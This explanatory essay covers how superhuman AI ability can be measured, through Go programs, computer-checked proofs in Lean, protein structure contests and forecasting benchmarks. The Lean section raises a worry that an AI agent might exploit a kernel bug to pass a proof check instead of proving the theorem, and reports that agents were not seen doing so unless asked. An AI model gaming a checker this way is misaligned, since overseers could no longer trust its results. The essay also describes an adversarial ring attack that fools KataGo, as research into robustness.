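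Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he used an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

Three games are a small sample. If Shin's chance in each game had been only 30%, he would still have won the match 22% of the time. Go programs may also have kept improving since 2019, even though the handicap then was similar. Shin is a stronger player than Lee was by then, partly through studying with AI, and KataGo would presumably have done better with more time.

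### An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

All of these opponents were built to play well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a program solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It plays better when it makes more "visits", roughly the positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing itself, while the adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and only from its own side's moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. Training began against weak, early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the adversary was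 winning often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary.

The second one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

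| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

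The adversary is still a poor Go player. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this because they give each player a single number. The adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo with 4,096 visits implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo with only 512 visits more than 600 points above the best human. Adding the two leads would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the best human.

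Their estimate of KataGo's own lead also relies on a chain of comparisons. The chain starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and reaches KataGo through games between programs. The estimate assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A will beat C by the combined margin, but the adversary is a clear exception.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine stones, a handicap so large that a professional receiving it would almost never lose to anyone. Judged by handicap, Pelrine would be at least nine stones stronger than that version of KataGo, while Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone handicap against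 a later version. Pelrine did better because he was exploiting a specific weakness.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. In a reply to the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a developer explains that such positions had previously been too rare for the network to learn a general way of judging them. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo that used 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

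Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including Wu's, by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
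| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from taking one back. The other attackers all used variations on the ring, which people can hardly tell apart and find no harder to defend against. But each variation could fool a network that had learned to stop the others.

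The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one known attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Most of the computing power goes into finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment.

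KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. That improves ordinary play, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still lost to the ring attack. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

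### What "outperforms 100% of humans" leaves open

It is hard to say whether KataGo belongs with Stockfish at level 5 of Google DeepMind's grid ("outperforms 100% of humans") or with AlphaGo at level 4, because its results depend heavily on what its opponents know. In 2022, it would presumably have won an even match against any professional who didn't know the ring attack. After learning the attack, Pelrine could beat it almost every time, even though the program hadn't changed.

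*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from such defeats that Go programs are probably not superhuman. That is right if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat them, but it goes too far if the word describes the quality of ordinary play, since the world's best player needed a two-stone handicap and far more time to win a match.

The relevant meaning depends on the use. A student who wants a normal game analysed can rely on KataGo's average strength. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud also has to consider its worst-case performance, because criminals will look for ways to fool it and reuse any that work.

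Worst-case strength is harder to measure, because a search that finds no weakness may simply have been too short. One rough measure is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins reliably. For KataGo in 2022, this was at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. An earlier version of the same adversary, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of games. A better method of attack could lower these figures.

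### Whether the method works outside games

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that chess is measurable because programs can compete with one another, which isn't possible in most work. Asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves would have worked for decades, but from the late 1990s the moves they preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Medicine has no equivalent to competition between programs. If an AI system finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the answer key will count it as an error. If it recommends a better treatment that looks harmful to doctors, they will reject it and never learn that it was better.

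The evidence that programs weren't far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue came from the matches against Kramnik, Kasparov and Adams. Manheim credits competition between programs instead, but a ranking of programs alone can't show how they compare with people, because it contains none.

Manheim is also too pessimistic about medicine. A chess result is useful because anyone can read it without understanding the moves, and medicine has results like that too, although they take longer. As he acknowledges, the invisible cancer may show up a year later, if someone checks. A randomised trial could also compare survival under an AI's treatment and the standard one, even if no doctor understood why the AI's treatment worked. Getting permission to try a treatment that experts believe is harmful would be harder.

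His argument is stronger for work such as legal strategy or school reform, where results come late and have many other causes. Making two AI systems compete wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to choose the better plan, and the ratings would reflect that person's preferences.

Even a clear outcome can stop being informative. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which he considers already safer than human drivers. Once a car causes almost no accidents, testers can't tell from its accident rate whether it is slightly or vastly better than a person. They could handicap the car, as stronger players are handicapped in chess and Go, for example by making it drive faster on a closed track until it does no better than a good driver at normal speed. A hospital could give a diagnostic system old scans of patients who later developed cancer, and measure how many months earlier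 than doctors it finds the disease.

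## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, as in chess and Go, fixed rules determine which moves are allowed, so a program can check every step of a proof even if nobody understands the whole. Such checking is especially useful now because AI has most clearly surpassed human achievement in mathematics, and AI systems write proofs much faster than people can read them.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. A computer nearly always does the checking because there are so many steps. One of Hales's examples is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, which he proved in 1998. The referees spent years on his proof and could report only that they were 99% certain of it. He then led a project to check it by computer,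 which finished in 2014.

### From a statement to a checked proof

Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A complete Lean proof can fit on one line:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the formal statement. It depends on the definitions of numbers and addition. In the usual definitions, every whole number is either 0 or the successor S(n) of another number n, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m).

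The last part, `rfl`, is the proof. It is short for "reflexivity" and amounts to the claim that the definitions make both sides the same. A small program, the kernel, tests that claim by applying the rules:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

If the statement had 5 on the right, the two sides wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

Longer proofs have the same parts. Lean FRO's *Lean Programming Language*, the website of Lean's developers, shows a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The example defines a prime as a number above 1 that no number between 1 and itself divides. The proof considers two cases. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, some number k between 1 and n divides it, and a prime factor of k also divides n. For 12, k could be 6, which has the prime factor 3. The second case applies the theorem to k while still proving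 it, which would normally be circular. Lean allows this because k is smaller than n, so the process must eventually stop.

An automatic tool fills in the routine steps of that proof, but nobody has to trust the tool, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to trust an AI system that writes one either.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several separately written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 to choose from.

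### Whether the theorem means what people think it means

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

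That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six small files that seem to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks catch three of them. Two rely on extra axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) or on placeholders for missing steps, and the third skips the kernel. The other three pass every kernel, and a person can catch them only by reading the statement and its definitions. For example, a file could redefine "5" to mean 4 before stating the theorem.

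Reading the definitions can take a lot of work. Experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but Mathlib doesn't cover everything. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

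People must also check that the code and the paper prove the same thing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw Lean code next to the paper might have assumed that it did. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code.

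### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), whose input s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, on how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try the combination. Near the end, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement in which polynomials replace whole numbers, but one ingredient of that proof had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested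 imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A sum of X terms needs a chain of √X links, so a million terms need 1,000 links. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after answering four questions.

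| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

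The first answer is unusually strong because the statement is older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote the statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The statement is also short. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the list of exceptions begins at −2.

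Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The release uses its own statements of this hypothesis, so they need closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of them rely on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros with a real part of 0. If the code had "at least 0" instead of "more than 0", both would be false.

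Checking the proof was quick compared with the search for it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files and an exported proof of about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted the export in 28 minutes on a large computer, and Breitner's checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

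On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo tried to prove the general version without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. The 940-page draft has not been formally checked, but a specialist can read it, whereas Alpöge's formally checked proof is nearly unreadable.

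Mathematicians accepted that the proof was correct much faster than they could learn from it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. He had made the Lean version long on purpose and suspects that most of it is unnecessary. The length of a proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem was. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution.

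### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere has a two-dimensional surface, and the four-dimensional sphere is its equivalent in five-dimensional space. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches this sphere continuously, without tearing or gluing, also matches it smoothly. A counterexample, called an "exotic" sphere, matches it continuously but not smoothly.

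GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matches with the function y = x³. The function matches each number with exactly one other, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there. That rules out only one way of matching the number line with itself, and other ways are smooth. To show that a sphere is exotic, a proof must rule out every smooth match with the standard sphere. The usual way is to find an invariant, a quantity that is equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs between the two spheres.

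According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, an unnamed internal OpenAI model wrote six papers, dated 4 December, totalling about 465 pages. The papers use two invariants. One comes from Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, and the other counts "monopoles", which are solutions to equations that originated in physics.

The Lean proof follows the monopole route and shows that the conjecture is false. It doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. OpenAI had not run the final Lean checks when it added the files to its public collection, but others soon did. By 5 December, a public build report showed that Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no missing steps, and 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reported the same result. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré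 disproof* (2026) separately began comparing the formal statement with the usual wording of the conjecture.

The Khovanov route builds on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but joked that this route might be nonsense because it had no Lean proof yet. Morrison started a project to write one and invited readers to have their AI systems work on it. Having helped invent the method, Morrison would once have been the natural referee, but Morrison's first response was to ask for a machine check.

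### Unsolved problems as tests

An open problem can serve as a test if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, among other things, four fifth powers can't add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, which excludes many important questions. With the proof checker Lean, a benchmark can also include problems that ask for a proof, once someone has written the formal statement.

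In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began the First Proof exercise by posing ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. They kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while people tried AI systems on the questions. Each question was therefore new to the models, and the organisers knew that a person could solve it. But the answers were ordinary written proofs, so experts had to read them. The design also can't measure ability far above the human level, because a person must solve each problem first.

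An older test is a list of 100 theorems that people spent 20 years formalising. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model completed the list in September by formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, so the list can't measure further progress. People had already proved all 100 theorems, so the list measured the ability to translate known proofs into a form a computer can check and to fill in missing steps.

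Open problems last longer, but they are poor measures in other ways. Nobody knows how hard one is until someone solves it. Euler's conjecture was disproved by a simple computer search after almost two centuries, so the time a problem has been open is only weak evidence of its difficulty. Forecasts are not much better. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 the forecast on one site was for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement it was still for around 2035.

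Failure is even harder to interpret. If a test in November had asked for a proof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, every system would have scored zero, however capable, because the conjecture is false. Asking for a proof or a disproof avoids this problem, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. A test that asks for an example may also be impossible to pass, because there may be no such example.

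Successes are also too few for precise comparisons. Suppose a test has 20 open problems and a system solves two. Even if the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the system's true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so a rival that solved three would not clearly be better. Each problem can also be used only once, because after someone publishes a solution, later models may have trained on it.

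Developers can choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate unless it also includes the failures. The famous problems AI has solved may also be the ones that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that this explanation no longer works for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Naming the problem beforehand makes the success much stronger evidence, but it doesn't separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's or show how many other problems the same effort would have solved.

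### Checked but not understood

Some critics deny that a proof nobody understands is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and must give them insight. They acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. For judging whether AI can settle a question, this is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", because the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument. The complaint is more serious for mathematics as a field, because mathematicians already assumed the hypothesis in other work, so much of what they hoped to gain from a proof was new ideas.

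People can come to understand a proof later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement about the same zeros. Human experts have worked out how that proof works. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify his proof.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but think a rushed one would waste resources at best and would probably do lasting damage.

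Conferences face a more immediate problem, because they use papers to judge people as well as results. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying new rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI now makes it easy to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 at recent editions.

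A formal proof would not address the committee's concern, since Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that its author understands why. The video tests the author directly, though only roughly. People can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote for them, and a ten-minute talk can't cover a 60,000-page argument. Public submissions may do more to discourage careless work, because authors risk their reputations even if the committee rejects the paper.

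### Beyond mathematics

Software is the most natural next use, because programs are also precise enough to prove things about. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. According to Lean FRO, in 2025 developers released Velvet, a tool for verifying ordinary step-by-step programs in Lean, and announced CSLib, a Lean library for computer science.

Breitner's con-leche is an example of verified software. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland found that an older version couldn't process the Riemann proof because it didn't support one of the definitions. This didn't violate the guarantee, which doesn't cover whether con-leche accepts every correct proof.

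As in mathematics, someone has to decide what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a customer list, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets that requirement, because an empty list is in order. The company must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input. Sorting needs only those two conditions, but a web browser or a hospital's record system would need thousands. People often realize they left out a condition only when the program does something they didn't want.

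Proofs about the physical world also depend on measurements. An engineer can prove that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength and the wind stays below a certain speed, but has to measure the steel and the wind to check whether those conditions hold. Similarly, a proof that an AI-designed drug binds to a protein in a simulation would not show whether the drug helps patients.

Nobody can write down in Lean what would make a legal strategy or a short story good, so there is no formal statement to prove. Formal verification can still help with parts of such work, such as the tax calculation in a shop's business plan, but deciding whether to open the shop would need a judge who understands customers.

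## Predictions that reality settles, and consistency checks before it does

One way to judge an AI system's plan for a shop is to open the shop and see whether it makes money. The person who reads the accounts doesn't need to understand customers as well as the system does. The same goes for any prediction that an experiment or event can settle. But the result may take years, the measurement may be wrong, and a good forecast can fail through bad luck.

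### Protein shapes that only the laboratory knows

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested programs that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have worked out but not yet released. The organisers publish only the sequences, and teams send in their predictions, typically within three weeks according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which prediction. Programs cannot have trained on the unreleased structures, and the test works even if no person could have predicted them.

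To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the laboratory one and compare the position of one carbon atom per amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their laboratory positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If the percentages are 60%, 80%, 96% and 100%, the score is 84.

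DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round with a total score two to three times the runner-up's. The score adds up how far a team is above the average on each protein. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the round, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the laboratory structures.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although many teams had the newer AlphaFold 3 by then. In 2024, the best prediction for every target had the right overall fold.

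Programs still fail on some of the contest's targets. One target was a piece of a bird virus protein that the laboratory had cut from a longer chain. Most programs predicted that one end would form a long helix, as it probably does in the full protein, but the shortened chain had folded back on itself. Programs also struggle with proteins that change shape when they attach to others. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that the success applies mainly to proteins with at least a distant relative among the known structures.

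### Errors in the laboratory structures

Flat scores don't prove that the programs have stopped improving, because laboratory structures contain errors too. Suppose a laboratory puts 10% of the atoms 3 ångströms from their true positions. A perfect prediction would have 90% of its atoms within 1 and 2 ångströms of the laboratory's positions and 100% within 4 and 8, so it would score 95, while a program that made the same mistake as the laboratory would score 100.

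Yuan and colleagues found signs of this problem. Predictions agreed less well with poor-quality laboratory structures, meaning those that break more of the known rules of chemistry. For one target, many programs predicted a helix where the laboratory structure has a loose loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be another shape the protein takes, though only more experiments could confirm that.

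A better comparison uses the laboratory's raw data. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), for example, produces signals, and researchers look for a structure that would explain them. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a study of three targets from the 2020 contest. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's predictions fitted the signals at least as well as the laboratories' structures did. For the third, a protein that moves around a lot, the laboratory's structure fitted better. In one case, researchers improved the laboratory structure by using the prediction to reanalyse the signals.

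Raw data allow predictions to be scored more accurately, but noise in the signals still limits that accuracy. Once two programs fit the signals to within the noise, only a more precise experiment or a harder kind of protein can distinguish them.

### AI against expert forecasters

To test forecasting, organisers collect probabilities, wait for the outcome and score the forecasts against it with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. Each question must state exactly what counts as the event happening. For example, one question from spring 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file a particular document with the US financial regulator before 15 March.

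Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets ten professional forecasters against "bots", AI programs that research and answer the questions by themselves. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, then compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with the professionals' combined forecast. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100, so a score of zero is a tie. If the professionals gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13.

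| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer figures. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is like giving 80% instead of 79.8% to something that happens, and is far too small to rule out luck. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, though nine of them had done so in spring.

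ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records over many earlier questions. Its "dataset" questions cover series such as share prices, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had moved ahead of them on those questions. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Overall, it and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

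A weakness of the ForecastBench comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, but the institute also says the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

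The other weakness is that forecasters could see the current market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number of comparisons. A program that repeated the price would therefore have been about level with the leaders, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of skill for both superforecasters and AI.

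Metaculus's results are better evidence, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Other contests give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. AI is now probably about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but none of these results shows that it is far better.

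### Luck, delay and questions that never resolve

A large lead would be hard to demonstrate anyway. As in the earlier rain example, a forecaster who gives 80% to an event with a true chance of 80% averages a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 60% averages 0.20. But the second forecaster does better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. It takes about 64 independent questions before the first forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out luck. If the second forecaster says 75% instead of 60%, it takes about 1,000. The number of questions needed to tell forecasters apart rises steeply as their forecasts approach the true probabilities.

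In spring 2026, professional forecasters and bots answered the same 99 questions on Metaculus. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the final scores were nearly level because the bots often won by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either group could be the better forecasters.

We also don't know the best possible score on real questions, because we don't know the true probabilities. In the example, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16, since the event is partly down to chance. When a system scores 0.16 on real questions, we can't tell whether it has reached the limit or missed something it could have known.

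The other drawback is the delay before forecasts can be scored. ForecastBench ranks a new system only after 50 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Longer-range forecasts take far longer to check. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Three years later, the institute could score them on only 38 near-term questions. Using old questions avoids the wait, but the answers may be in a model's training data.

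Some of the most useful questions never get a definite answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast. If it wins and the market crashes, that doesn't show that the party caused the crash. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

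The institute's researchers are now trying a strategy game, Freeciv, as a substitute for history. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which reveals both the true probabilities and the effect of the decision. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to predict than the game. The hope is that the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts will be similar in both.

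Alexander also says that forecasters do badly on AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

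### Forecasting scientific results

Being good at science doesn't seem to make a model good at predicting what scientists will find. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned them into CUSP, a test of 17,429 questions. Each question asks the model to predict whether a result will appear by a given date, predict when it will appear, choose which of four methods will work, or propose a method itself.

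GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models tested, picked the right method 79% of the time, where random guessing would have scored 25%. It correctly predicted whether a result would appear 49% of the time, and no model got above 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method, its plans were often feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did.

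One result was that certain drugs make morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that this finding would not appear by December 2025, on the grounds that such a narrow result was unlikely, but it did appear. The model also answered "yes" to an altered version in which the drugs did not improve pain relief. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029, almost four years too late.

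These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that models can't foresee scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time on results published before its training data ended, so its poor performance isn't specific to later results. The yes-or-no questions may largely test whether a model can tell a real finding from a slightly altered one.

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. But the test included only results that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects half of a group of advances by 2026 and the other half by 2030. A test that includes only the early half will make that forecaster look too pessimistic. A fairer test would use a list of possible advances written beforehand and also count those that never arrive.

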